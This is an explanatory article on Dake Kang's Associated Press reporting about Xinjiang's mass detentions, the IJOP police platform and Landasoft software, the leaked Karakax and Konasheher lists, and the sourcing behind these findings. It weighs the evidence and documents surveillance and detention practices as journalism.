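# Dake Kang's reporting on surveillance and predictive policing in Xinjiang

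## Dake Kang, Xinjiang and the sources of his reporting

Dake Kang is a Beijing-based journalist for the Associated Press (AP) who covers Chinese politics, technology and society. Much of his reporting is about Xinjiang, a region in China's far west that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. From about 2017, the Chinese government held Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other minorities there without trial in detention camps, which it calls vocational training centers. Kang has written about whom officials detained and why, and about the police software that helped them choose.

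Kang studied history and mathematics at the University of Chicago and graduated in 2016. His coverage of China's response to COVID-19 was a finalist for the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for Investigative Reporting, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago alumni earn Pulitzer Prizes for international, local and national reporting* (2026). In May 2026 he shared the Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting with AP colleagues Garance Burke, Byron Tau and Aniruddha Ghosal and freelance privacy and security journalist Yael Grauer. The Pulitzer Prizes (2026) cited them for "an astonishing global investigation into state-of-the-art tools of mass surveillance".

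Only part of the winning series deals with Xinjiang. An AP report in Newsday lists other articles on the US Border Patrol's use of license plate data to track drivers, the Israeli military's use of American computing services, and how China got around American limits on advanced chips. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), the September 9, 2025 article on American technology and the Chinese police, tells Xinjiang's story alongside that of a farming family in eastern China who are fighting the seizure of their land. Fortune's copy names only Kang, but the investigation started from a leak that Grauer obtained, and *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest from the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, credits it to both of them.

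### The crackdown, 2009 to 2019

In July 2009 riots broke out in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, after images of a Uyghur being lynched at a toy factory spread online. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) says nearly 200 people died, most of them Han Chinese, the country's majority, while Kang writes of hundreds of deaths. The government sent troops and cut the region's phone and internet connections. Three engineers who worked for the Xinjiang government at the time told AP that officials concluded in secret meetings that the police had missed the warning signs. The police had databases, but nobody had connected them, so the region set out to merge records from banks, railways and phone companies into a central database.

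From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. In 2014, bombs went off at a train station in Ürümqi hours after China's leader, Xi Jinping, finished a visit to the region. Xi declared a "People's War on Terror". An AP story in the Los Angeles Times (2019) quotes his instructions, as reported by state media: "Set up nets above and snares below." Nureli Abliz, one of the three engineers, recalled officials deciding that "they weren't surveilling Uyghurs closely enough".

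The mass detentions began more than two years later. Chen Quanguo, a hard-line official from Tibet, became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, and the crackdown started late that year. The first large wave of detentions followed in 2017. ICIJ reports that police in some southern villages had orders to detain nearly 40% of the adults.

At first the government kept the camps secret. Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, acknowledged them in October 2018, after satellite images and witnesses had made them difficult to deny. He described them as vocational institutions for people suspected of extremism. In an August 2019 white paper, the government called the centers a success and credited them with three years without terrorist attacks. In December 2019 Zakir told reporters in Beijing that all the trainees had "graduated", implying that the camps had closed.

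The usual estimate is that about a million people were detained. The BBC (2019) attributes it to the United Nations, which cited credible reports that up to a million Uyghurs were being held. Local officials disputed this outside estimate and said the true number was far lower. The 2019 AP story gives a higher figure of up to 1.8 million, but it includes everyone researchers believed the authorities had detained at some point, even those already released. Kang (2025) gives a figure of around a million for "camps and prisons" together. Including prisons matters when assessing the official claim of 2019, because closing a camp does not free former detainees whom a court has since sent to prison.

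### Predictive policing and the IJOP

Predictive policing means analyzing collected data to pick out people or places for police attention before any crime has occurred. Some systems produce only a list of streets to patrol, but in Xinjiang the result was a list of names. China's police ministry began moving toward predictive policing in 2003, when it started to adopt "intelligence-led policing", a British model from the 1990s that centers police decisions on the analysis of information. In China, predictive policing also aims to prevent protests. A person detained because of a forecast gains little by showing that he or she has done nothing, and Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organization in New York, objects that such systems threaten the presumption of innocence.

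The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the Xinjiang police system that combines data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate or detain. Its name comes from a Chinese military doctrine that links command, communications and surveillance in a single "system of systems". The Xinjiang police began posting procurement notices for the IJOP in August 2016, the month Chen was appointed. Kashgar, a prefecture in the south, was apparently one of the first places to use it regularly.

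### Who revealed what

Most of this was public before Kang wrote about leaked detention records. In February 2018, Human Rights Watch's *China* gave the first public account of the IJOP. It drew on procurement notices, official reports and interviews, including two with people who had seen the platform produce lists of residents for the police to round up. Human Rights Watch could say little about how the platform analyzed its data.

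Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* followed in May 2019. The organization had obtained a copy of the phone app officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. The app's menus and code showed what information officials had to collect and which kinds of behavior the system treated as suspicious. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they saw the forms but not the records of individual people.

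In November 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a set of Chinese government papers from an anonymous source. More than 75 journalists from ICIJ and 17 partner organizations worked on them, and AP took part as a member of the consortium. The set contained only a nine-page manual for running the camps, four bulletins about the IJOP totaling 11 pages, and a court sentence. The manual and bulletins were the first classified documents on the camps and the platform to leak, and they contradicted the government's claim that the camps provided voluntary job training. According to one bulletin, the IJOP produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in a single week of June 2017. Kang's 2025 article repeats that number, and readers may mistake it for a finding of the later investigation. The Chinese embassy in London called the papers "pure fabrication and fake news".

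The next leak was the Karakax list, a record of 311 detainees from Karakax County with officials' reasons for holding or releasing them. Kang (2020) reported on it in February 2020 in *Leaked data shows how China detained Uighurs due to religion*. The list added officials' notes on particular families to the rules and totals in the China Cables. VICE News and several other outlets also received it. According to VICE, it came from the same source as the China Cables, so the two leaks are less independent of each other than they look. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch (2020) described another list, of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the IJOP had apparently flagged.

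Grauer's 2021 article in The Intercept, *Revealed*, drew on a far larger body of records, a 52-gigabyte police database centered on Ürümqi with close to 250 million rows. It held police reports, minutes of neighborhood meetings, records of checkpoint stops and millions of text messages. The police had compiled it using a reporting tool from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance software company, and some of its documents showed the IJOP sending local officers orders to investigate people. The article documented Landasoft's work for the Xinjiang police four years before AP published its investigation.

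In 2025, Kang, Grauer and their colleagues added evidence from inside Landasoft and reported on the role of American companies. Landasoft's emails documented its dealings with the Xinjiang police and tied its product to i2, software that maps links between people, events and records for police analysts. IBM, the American computer company, bought i2 in 2011, and Landasoft used to sell it. Former officials and engineers, some of them named, described how they had planned or used the system. In the Amanpour and Company interview *How U.S. Tech Created China's Police State* (2025), Kang said that earlier reporting had shown American companies selling components and products to the Chinese police, while the new documents showed them helping to design the whole apparatus.

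In 2018, Human Rights Watch reported that procurement notices named a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, as the IJOP's supplier, whereas Kang wrote in 2025 that Landasoft's software powered the platform. Both can be true, since a system of this size may well have several suppliers, but the AP article does not explain which company built which part.

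### How the team worked on the 2025 investigation

Grauer obtained a trove of emails and documents in 2021, according to Study Hall's *From Layoff To Pulitzer* (2026), and then worked with AP's reporters to verify and analyze the material. AP counts three years of work in all. Kang (2025), in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, lists what they used:

- Over 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a large database, which came through an intermediary. Kang does not say how this database relates to the one in Grauer's article of 2021.
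- Thousands of pages of classified blueprints, other government documents and accounting ledgers from Huadi, a Chinese military contractor that worked with IBM. A whistleblower took them out of China, and an intermediary handed them to AP.
- Hundreds of marketing presentations, pamphlets and posts. Reporters collected them from the companies themselves, at police trade shows and on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform.
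- Over 4,000 Chinese procurement bids from ChinaFile, a digital magazine of the non-profit Asia Society, and others that AP found separately.
- Public records such as research papers, corporate filings and court judgments, most of which the reporters gathered inside China.

The team also spoke to more than 100 people, including engineers, executives, officials and police officers from China and the United States. AP based its account of how the system worked in Xinjiang on internal documents, a leaked copy of the Landasoft software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from the region. The team searched in a dozen territories on three continents to find such people. Chinese authorities tracked down some of the reporters, stopped them and took them in for questioning.

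Reporters checked the two big leaks in different ways. They searched for the phone numbers in the Landasoft files and compared the contents with public information. Chinese corporate records confirmed that Landasoft had been a reseller of i2. Such checks are fairly strong evidence, because a forger of 20,000 emails would have to get many small facts right. For the Huadi papers, the reporters consulted three outside experts on Chinese surveillance, who all judged them authentic. Conor Healy of IPVM, a surveillance research publication, called it "effectively inconceivable that they are not legitimate" and found them consistent with hundreds of similar documents he had reviewed. Kang does not name the other two experts. Neither Landasoft nor Huadi answered AP's questions, so neither has confirmed or disputed the files.

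Outsiders can repeat only some of this work. The whistleblower and the intermediaries declined to be named for fear of retribution, a reasonable fear given what the documents describe. But their anonymity means readers can't trace the files from the companies' computers to AP, or learn whether someone withheld some of them along the way. Even genuine documents can give a lopsided picture if someone has selected them. By comparison, Human Rights Watch put its screenshots of the police app online, and The Intercept published documents with its article.

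The interviews have a similar weakness, because most of the people from China spoke anonymously to protect themselves and their families. Of the three engineers who described the secret meetings after the 2009 riots, only Abliz, who now lives in Germany, gave a name. Readers have only the three engineers' memories as evidence of what officials said in those meetings, and another journalist could seek out only Abliz. AP did check some of what the engineers said against government contracts, including their account of which American products the Xinjiang police were already using in 2009.

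Even an authentic document may prove less than it seems to. An email shows what an employee wrote, but people who sell software exaggerate. A blueprint shows what a contractor planned to build, and a procurement bid shows what a police bureau wanted to buy. The best-supported findings are those where a leaked document agrees with a public source. For example, both the leaked emails and Chinese corporate records show that Landasoft was once an IBM partner. IBM also told AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, which implies that the two companies had ties before then.

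## The Karakax list and two visits to Xinjiang

Kang's February 2020 article is based on a single document, the Karakax list. All 311 detainees on the list have relatives abroad, and it also covers more than 2,000 of their relatives, neighbors and friends. Its most recent date is in March 2019. Kang notes that it doesn't identify the government department that compiled it.

Two longer analyses of the same file came out within about a day of the article. Adrian Zenz, a senior fellow at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington whom Kang quotes, wrote *The Karakax List* (2020). Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski of the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP) wrote *Ideological Transformation* (2020).

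Anderson and colleagues think the list came from Bostan, a subdistrict of the county seat, because all 311 detainees fell under its eight neighborhood offices and some entries contain the phrase "neighborhood office opinion". The list is limited as evidence about Xinjiang as a whole because it covers part of one county of about 650,000 people, and its compilers picked out detainees whose relatives had gone abroad and not come back.

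### How officials built an entry

The list runs to 667 rows, because officials assessed many detainees more than once, and some as many as six times. A row starts with the person's name, address and identity number, the camp and the date of detention. Next comes the reason for detention, sometimes as short as "relatives abroad" or "thinking is hard to grasp". The longest column is a dossier that officials called the "three circles":

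- The family circle covers parents, in-laws, spouse, children and siblings. Officials noted how they behaved and counted how many were in prison or in a camp.
- The community circle covers neighbors and friends, often with only a count of those in detention.
- The religious circle records who taught the detainee about Islam, and habits such as praying, fasting and going to the mosque.

Officials also graded households as "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy", attitudes as "ordinary" or "good", and a family's religious atmosphere as "light" or "heavy". In the last column they recommended whether to release the detainee. Neither Zenz nor Anderson and colleagues describe a formula for turning the grades into a recommendation.

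The recommendation could change from one row to the next. Zenz gives the example of a detainee with five rows. Officials first recommended release because the relatives' behavior was "very good", then changed their minds because the family relationships were "complicated". They later recommended release again for the original reason. In the last row they kept the person detained, apparently because of a move to the strictest area of the camp.

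### The imam's sons and the pharmacist

Memtimin Emer was an imam in his eighties. The authorities had removed him from his post in 1997 and barred him from teaching. By 2009, according to his former student Abdullah Muhammad, he was making his living from traditional medicine. In 2017 and 2018 the authorities sentenced him to up to 12 years in prison. The list charges him with "stirring up terrorism", acting as an unauthorized imam, following the strict Wahhabi sect of Saudi Arabia, and illegal religious teaching. Muhammad told Kang that the charges were false.

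Emer's three sons in China had no convictions, but officials sent all of them to camps during 2017. The reasons included having too many children, trying to travel abroad, making the pilgrimage to Mecca and being "untrustworthy". When officials considered whether to release the sons, they took the father into account. They wrote of the eldest, Ablikim, "His father taught him how to pray." They described the family's religious atmosphere as "thick" when assessing the youngest, and recommended that he "continue training". Officials also recorded Emer's sentence in a neighbor's dossier.

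A photograph published with Kang's 2020 article shows the family circle from one son's entry, which lists 11 relatives, two of them in prison and one in a camp. The entry gives the father's sentence as 12 years but places him in "the training center at the old vocational school", one of the four camps on the list, so evidently a person with a prison sentence could still be in a camp.

Officials said they detained Tohti Himit, a pharmacist, because he had made several trips to one of 26 "key" countries, most of them Muslim. A former employee remembered him as a secular man without a beard who did not go to the mosque. Officials had found three mosque visits, all in 2008, for his grandfather's funeral on March 10 and, later that year, for one act of worship and one festival. They also said he had gone to Anhui, a province far from Xinjiang, in 2014 to get a passport and travel abroad. From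 this they concluded that he was "certainly dangerous" and should "continue training". The details Kang reports from the entry include no violence or plans for violence, and the mosque visits were about ten years old.

### Who gathered the information

The list includes details that a camera could not have recorded, such as who taught Ablikim to pray. Kang reports that officials posted at mosques, stationed in communities and sent to people's homes collected much of the information. Zenz describes their routine using other local documents. In February 2017, about eight weeks before the mass detentions began, Hotan prefecture, which includes Karakax, made each official, village police officer and work team member responsible for 40 households. They visited homes during the day and met in the evening to review what they had found. The list also appears to have been typed by hand, since 29 of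 its 1,815 identity numbers have a digit too many or too few.

The IJOP appears on the list, mostly because it had flagged detainees' relatives and neighbors. Officials did not always detain people it flagged. Anderson and colleagues cite a flagged woman who was not sent to a camp because her employer vouched for her. Zenz sorted the reasons for detention into eight groups, and IJOP flags ranked only sixth. This may understate the platform's role, since officials could have learned of someone from a flag and then recorded a different reason, such as a passport application. Still, the list supports only the fairly modest claim that software helped to pick out suspects in Karakax, while officials gathered much of the evidence themselves and wrote the judgments.

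### Reasons for detention and release

Kang wrote that the main reasons for the detentions were religion and family ties, but the counts by Anderson and colleagues complicate this. The most common reasons in their counts are below, and one person can have several.

| Reason | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Breaking birth limits | 115 |
| "Unsafe" person born in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s | 91 |
| Earlier conviction or other offense | 40 |
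| Veil or beard (own or wife's) | 33 |
| Applying for a passport | 25 |
| Religious practice | 23 |
| International travel | 20 |
| "Infection" with extremist religious thought | 19 |

Zenz also found that violating birth limits was the most common reason for detention, though he counted differently and included detained relatives. The three religious rows in the table add up to 75, well short of 115. The second row is perhaps the strangest, because it amounts to detaining people for their age. Officials wrote that one such "untrustworthy" person, born in the 1990s, had no extreme religious thinking.

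Religion mattered more for who stayed in detention. Officials recommended continued detention or something harsher for 12.5% of the 311, but for 25.3% of those with a religious reason on file. Zenz used logistic regression to estimate how a religious reason changed the odds of release, holding age, links abroad and the "untrustworthy" label fixed. It cut the odds to about a third and was the only statistically significant factor. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.72 times the odds, and the model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

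Kang's claims about families are harder to test. He wrote that people with detained relatives were far more likely to end up in a camp. The list alone can't show that, because it includes no families without a detainee for comparison. He also wrote that family background and attitude mattered more than the detainee's own behavior in decisions on release. Zenz found that officials mentioned the family's behavior in 59.7% of cases, so it clearly mattered. But Zenz's regression did not include it, and Kang gives no figures for the comparison.

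Officials recommended most detainees for release, unlike Emer's sons and Himit. By Zenz's count, they recommended releasing 74.3% of the detainees, and another 13.2% once they had completed a year. The counts by Anderson and colleagues are within a few people of his. This partly supports the government's statement that people were leaving the camps. However, release often meant supervision by the neighborhood office, and officials assigned 41 people to work in an industrial park. They let one detainee work there but refused to let the person "finish" the program. Anderson and colleagues think the work was probably forced labor. The entries do not show whether people could refuse it, though that detainee's case suggests that at least some could not. At a UHRP event in Washington, Zenz described the detainees as "released into unfreedom", according to ICIJ's *New Leak Shows How China Targets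 Uighurs in Xinjiang*.

### Authenticity and the Chinese government's reply

Kang, Zenz and UHRP all worked from the same leaked file, so their agreement isn't evidence that the file is genuine. AP checked the file by interviewing former Karakax residents, running details through Chinese identity verification tools and comparing the list with other lists and documents. Kang does not say how many of the 311 people the reporters confirmed this way.

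Zenz compared the identity numbers on the list with a cache of local government files, a leaked database from the facial recognition company SenseNets, and government websites, and matched 337 people. He calculates that someone inventing valid numbers at random would match 337 real people less than once in 10^419 attempts. That figure is far too extreme, because it leaves out the numbers he could not match. About one in 18 valid Karakax numbers belongs to a real Uyghur resident, so inventing numbers for the 1,432 people who have them on the list would produce about 80 real ones. Zenz found 337 using incomplete records, and checked the names too, which rules out random invention. A forger with a real population register could have passed the test, as Zenz more or less concedes, but would also have needed to know the camps' internal terms and procedures.

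Asked whether Xinjiang was targeting religious people and their families, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said "this kind of nonsense is not worth commenting ...". The Xinjiang government did not answer AP's faxes.

Officials gave a fuller reply at a press conference in Ürümqi five days after the article. In *Officials*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Cui and Mao (2020) report that the head of Karakax County, Mehmutjan Umarjan, called the list a fabrication by separatists. But he also said that most of the 311 lived in the Bostan neighborhood and had been working normally throughout. He said that only "very few" had attended the centers and only 19 had contacts overseas. Officials had not answered questions from CNN, which had also received the list, and did not invite it to the press conference.

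Umarjan thus confirmed that most of these people exist and live where the list places them, but he disputed that officials had detained them. Officials presented one resident at the press conference, who said that he often called his father abroad. His statement is weak evidence because he was speaking about his own freedom at a government event, and reporters would need to interview the others without officials present.

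### Two trips in 2021

By 2021 the government had been saying for more than a year that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Kang made two trips to Xinjiang for his article on what had changed. The Associated Press says he made the first privately, with photographer Han Guan Ng and video journalist Emily Wang. The second was a government tour for foreign reporters in April 2021, which he joined with photographer Mark Schiefelbein and news director Ken Moritsugu. The first trip allowed him to check some official claims made on the tour. Officials told him that a mosque was open 24 hours a day, but he had found it closed on his earlier visit.

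Much of the visible police state had gone. Kang wrote in his Associated Press article that the razor wire around public buildings had nearly all disappeared, along with the armored personnel carriers and many of the surveillance cameras, checkpoints and police stations. Teenage boys flirted with girls at rollerblading rinks. Some Uyghurs asked for his contact details, which had never happened on his earlier visits.

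The authorities still watched him closely. A dozen cars followed him through the city of Aksu at four in the morning. Almost no hotel would take foreigners, so the team spent one night in their car at a highway rest stop while their minders shone headlights at them. A cashier chatted with the reporters about declining sales, and then the men tailing them visited her. When the reporters came back, she made a zipping motion across her mouth and ran out of the store.

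Kang also wrote that Uyghurs could hardly ever get passports, that many could not leave the region, and that those living elsewhere in China had to report regularly to the police. He gave no source for most of these rules, though a Han woman in a tailor's shop near Kashgar told his colleague that most Uyghurs could not go far from home. In one Kashgar neighborhood, he saw the words "Empty House" on every third or fourth home, but he did not say where the residents had gone.

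A visitor can notice that cameras and checkpoints are gone but can't see a police database. So the trips are good evidence that street policing had eased, but little evidence of whether the police were analyzing less data.

Kang offered two possible explanations for the change. Western criticism and sanctions may have pushed the authorities to ease controls, or the authorities may have judged that they had subdued the Uyghurs enough to relax. He did not choose between them, and nothing he saw on the trips could have shown which was right.

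He told AP that the hard part was writing about "an atrocity lightening up" while emphasizing that it "continues to be an atrocity". Gene Bunin, the founder of the Xinjiang Victims Database, which documents individual detainees, predicted that Uyghur activists and "the tankie trolls", meaning online defenders of communist governments, would hate the article for not fitting their agendas. "But it's the truth," he added. Goldkorn (2021) relayed the comment in *Editor’s note for Monday, October 11, 2021* on The China Project, a news site.

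### From camps to prisons

Many camps had closed. On the tour, officials showed Kang a vocational school in Peyzawat County. It had an ordinary fence where he had seen barbed wire and watchtowers three years earlier. On their own, the reporters found at least three other apparent camps that had become apartments or offices. They also came across three large permanent detention facilities.

Associated Press' *Room for 10,000* (2021), another article by Kang from the April tour, is about the largest of these, the Ürümqi No. 3 Detention Center at Dabancheng. The center covers 220 acres and holds people before trial. AP was the first Western news organization to go inside. Its reporters estimated that the center could hold about 10,000 people, based on satellite images and the cells and benches they saw. One section had an estimated 240 cells, and the six to ten inmates in each took up half the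 benches. This implies that the section could hold roughly 2,900 to 4,800 people, so the estimate of 10,000 depends heavily on satellite images of the rest of the center.

The city's police chief, Zhao Zhongwei, insisted that the center had "no connection" with the training centers. The Associated Press' *Inside China's largest detention center* recounts how Kang checked this claim against old photographs, satellite images and a contract. A Reuters picture from September 2018 shows the entrance with a sign for the Ürümqi vocational training center. A former construction contractor who visited in 2018 told AP that it was the same place, and that the authorities had converted it in 2019 and switched the nameplate. This is strong evidence that the building changed function, but it doesn't show how many of the people inside stayed. The center was well below capacity, with one section closed.

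Better evidence on numbers came in May 2022, when Huizhong Wu and Kang reported in *Uyghur county in China has highest prison rate in the world* on a leaked list of more than 10,000 Uyghurs from Konasheher County whom courts had sentenced to prison. The county has about 267,000 people, so nearly one in 25 was on the list. The sentences ran from two to 25 years and averaged nine. The list covered terrorism, religious extremism and vague charges such as "picking quarrels and provoking troubles", but not ordinary crimes such as murder and theft.

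Bunin had obtained the list from an anonymous source, and the Uyghur linguist Abduweli Ayup passed it to AP. Ayup had also given UHRP the Karakax list. Eight Uyghurs recognized 194 people on Bunin's list. This is under 2% of the names, but AP also checked identity numbers, legal notices and recorded phone calls with officials. A Xinjiang spokesman, Elijan Anayat, said the sentences followed the law and that China did not target Uyghurs.

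The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* gives a similar imprisonment rate for the whole region, so Konasheher does not seem to be an outlier. Prison sentences also became much longer. About 10.8% of the people sentenced in Xinjiang before 2017 got more than five years, compared with 87% in 2017, according to official court statistics cited by Human Rights Watch.

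Detention continued after 2019, but "moved into prisons" is only partly right, because the courts seem to have been filling the prisons while the camps were still full. Those prisoners seem to have stayed when most of the camps closed. According to Uyghurs in exile, most of the Konasheher prisoners were arrested in 2017, two years before the government announced that the camps had emptied. The Karakax list includes 137 people with prison sentences, and Zenz's figures imply that only seven of them had gone through a camp first. The list stops in 2019, so some detainees may have gone from camp to prison later.

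Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) describes the same two tracks. It concludes that the authorities had largely wound down the camps by late 2019, and estimates that courts gave prison terms to around half a million people in the mass sentencing that began in 2017. The estimate draws partly on AP's figures for Konasheher, so it does not independently confirm them. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) cites a UHRP count, based on official data, of more than 578,000 people prosecuted in Xinjiang from 2017 to 2022. The count presumably includes people prosecuted for ordinary crimes.

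Neither number shows how many people are in prison now. Prisoners began to finish their terms in large numbers only in 2022, and a nine-year sentence that started in 2017 ends in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *China decade of impunity for crimes against Uyghurs* (2026) still puts the number of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in prison in the hundreds of thousands. Outsiders can't be much more exact because the government stopped publishing Xinjiang's arrest statistics after those for 2019.

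## How the police software chose people for detention

The Karakax list records officials' judgments on detainees, but it gives little idea of how the IJOP had picked anyone out in the first place. Kang's 2025 article on American technology fills in much of this, and earlier leaks fill in more. The process was only partly automatic:

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Cameras, checkpoints and phone scanners, plus officials on home visits |
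| Merging records into dossiers | Software |
| Tagging people | Software, partly from details that officials had typed in |
| Producing a list of names | Software, following rules that people had set |
| Questioning | Officials and police |
| Working out a risk score | Officials, by adding up a form |
| Deciding to detain | Officials and police, often under quotas |

Not everyone went through all of these steps. An alarm at a checkpoint could send a person straight to a police station.

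### Gathering the data

After the 2009 riots, Xinjiang began building a central database of bank, rail, phone and police records. Officials wanted it to hold complete information on every suspicious person and on relatives going back three generations, according to the three engineers who spoke to AP. In April 2015 one of them, Nureli Abliz, attended a closed-door exposition where Landasoft was advertising software for detaining extremists before they caused trouble. "I thought then that this was the end of humanity," he told AP. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn.

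The authorities then collected far more data. Workers installed millions of cameras and wired over 7,000 police outposts, and nearly 100,000 new officers went door to door for names, addresses, fingerprints and face scans. In its 2019 analysis of the police app, Human Rights Watch found signs that the IJOP also drew on electricity use, package deliveries and visits to gas stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. At some checkpoints, gates called "data doors" secretly recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones as they walked through. The system linked personal data to each resident's national identity number.

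Face scans were part of daily life by 2017. At the bazaar in Hotan, shoppers had to put their identity cards on a reader while a machine scanned their faces, according to *Thought police instill fear in western China* (2017), an AP story in the Macau Daily Times. The database that The Intercept obtained includes a 2018 report from Qidaowan, an area of Ürümqi with about 30,000 residents. In one week, officers there ran facial recognition on 935 people and plugged 2,057 people's phones into the "anti-terrorism sword", a scanner that searches for banned material, but they found no suspects.

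### Tags and the "Push Alert" button

Landasoft's software combined the data into dossiers on much of the population and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Hundreds of thousands of people had the tag "untrustworthy", according to leaked messages. *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, AP's summary of its evidence in The Denver Gazette, describes the platform as tagging hundreds of thousands "as potential terrorists". That is a stronger claim, since officials in Karakax also used "untrustworthy" for people they did not accuse of anything specific.

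In May 2017 a district office in Ürümqi made Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher who now lives in the Netherlands, the head of her apartment building, responsible for collecting information on her neighbors. When she asked what the data was for, a young Uyghur official turned to a Landasoft program with lists of names and tags, including "Goes out at night", "Overseas phone" and "unemployed". He or she clicked a button labeled "Push Alert", and the screen filled with names. The official explained that the police would detain and interrogate these people over suspected links to terrorism, and Sidik told AP she knew they would disappear.

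Although a person pressed the button, the program supplied the names. It isn't clear from Sidik's account which tags, or how many, put someone on the list. The police app gives a better idea of the rules. Human Rights Watch found that many were simple "if a, then b" conditions. One, for example, called for an investigation if the person buying gas for a car was not its registered owner. Other rules picked out people who had stayed abroad "too long", whose phones had dropped off the network, or whose relatives had taken out a new phone number.

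### From an alert to questioning

Many alerts were orders to investigate rather than to detain. When a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the app sent an official the meter reading and the dates. The official had to find out why and choose an answer from a menu, which included new appliances, renovation and "no explanation". The official then noted whether the police should investigate further.

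Checkpoint alerts could leave officers less discretion. The app's code contained three possible instructions for when the system matched a person: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

According to a 2018 police report in The Intercept's database, the IJOP ordered police in Ürümqi to investigate a WeChat group that was offering free travel, because many of its 200 or so members were relatives of prisoners. The police rounded up one man, a Uyghur with no criminal record who had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion". He was not sent to a camp, but the police confiscated his phone and had the community monitor him, apparently because his eldest sister had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group.

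### A risk score worked through

According to Kang, administrators questioned the people the software had tagged, computed risk scores and decided whom to detain. The scores often started at 100, with deductions for suspicious traits. Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs' Security Risk* describes one such form, which a neighborhood committee in Ürümqi filled in for 13 Uyghur residents in July 2017. Each resident lost 10 points for each of these that applied:

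- being Uyghur
- being between 15 and 55 years old
- being unemployed
- having a passport
- praying daily
- having religious knowledge
- having visited one of 26 flagged countries
- having returned late to China
- having a link with a foreign country
- having children who were homeschooled

A score of 80 or more meant "safe", 50 to 70 "average", and anything below 50 "unsafe".

Misir Emet, aged 29, started with 100 points and lost 10 each for being Uyghur, for age and for being unemployed, which gives 70, or "average". Ibrahim Ismail, aged 85, lost nothing for age, but he lost 10 points each for being Uyghur, having a passport, praying daily, having religious knowledge and having visited a flagged country. That gives 50, which was still "average", but one more deduction would have made him "unsafe".

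None of the ten items concerns violence or crime. A Uyghur aged 15 to 55 could score at most 80, so losing a job was enough to lower their rating from "safe" to "average". Of the 13 residents, 11 scored 80 or more, and none had the six deductions needed for an "unsafe" rating. If the committee's list was typical, this form alone would not account for the number of people detained.

A neighborhood police official told AP in 2017 that every community committee in Ürümqi had to make similar assessments. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms* describes a form that the Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut Izgil took with him when he fled that year. It lists the same ten items and has a separate mark for people the IJOP had targeted, so officials could take account of a flag as well as the score. The project says people labeled untrustworthy ran a high risk of detention, but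 it does not give a score at which detention became automatic. Kang also mentions a deduction for growing a beard, which isn't among the ten items, so there were presumably other versions of the form.

### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened after a flag come from one of the China Cables, Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017). It covers June 19 to 25, 2017, and only four prefectures in southern Xinjiang. Officials there reported these results for the 24,412 people the IJOP had named:

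| Outcome | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

By the end of the week, two-thirds of the people on the list were in a camp or a police cell. The wording of the second row suggests that officials would have detained those people too if they could. Officials reported, among other problems, that some people had moved away and that some identity papers belonged to the dead. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that the authorities thought almost everyone the system named deserved detention or internment. That fits the figures, since only about one in 12 were put under surveillance instead. Officials checked the names, but they had at most a few days for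 each person and seem to have seldom decided that a flag was wrong.

Officials in Hotan sent 92% of the flagged people to camps or criminal detention, while those in Kizilsu, a prefecture on the Kyrgyz border, sent only 32%. Local officials probably had some freedom to decide, although the platform may also have flagged different kinds of people in each prefecture. The prefecture totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the reported total of 24,412, so at least one number is wrong, but an error of that size can't explain the gap between Hotan and Kizilsu.

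The bulletin also has instructions for future weeks. Officials were to use a person's tags to choose among criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and lighter controls, and to treat people with several tags more harshly. The bulletin describes public officials and students as "difficult to handle". Public officials with no confirmed problem could settle the matter with their employers and write a guarantee.

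### Quotas and belief in the computer

Abliz said officers went along with the lists because their superiors told them "computers cannot lie" and that the IJOP's targets were "absolutely correct". He blamed the technology companies for telling the government that their software was perfect. He also said that officials would rather detain thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal, which gave them little reason to overrule even a flag they doubted.

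In February 2018, the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss first told her that it must be a mistake because she was a good person. Then he found her name in the system and told her that she would end up in the camps. An officer ordered her to sign a confession without telling her what she had done. She told AP that the authorities saw no need to give reasons, since the IJOP had listed her.

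The system could flag police officers too. In 2018 Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, had to go with dozens of others to arrest a young officer at his home. The officer had forced many people into the camps, and the system had now flagged him. He embraced his pregnant wife, who was sobbing. Liu was too afraid to refuse to take part. His account is good evidence of the fear among officials, but he doesn't say why the system flagged the officer.

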